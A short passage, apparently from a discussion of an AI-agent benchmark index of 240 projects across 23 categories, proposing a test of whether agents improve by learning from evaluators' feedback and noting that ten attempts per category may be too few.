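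The index could also directly test whether agents learn on the job. Researchers could give one agent the evaluators' written reasons after each project, let it keep notes, and compare its later results with those of an identical agent that starts afresh every time. The 240 projects come from 23 categories, so an agent would get only about ten attempts per category on average. That is far less practice than the freelancers had, so a fair test would probably need more projects in each category.
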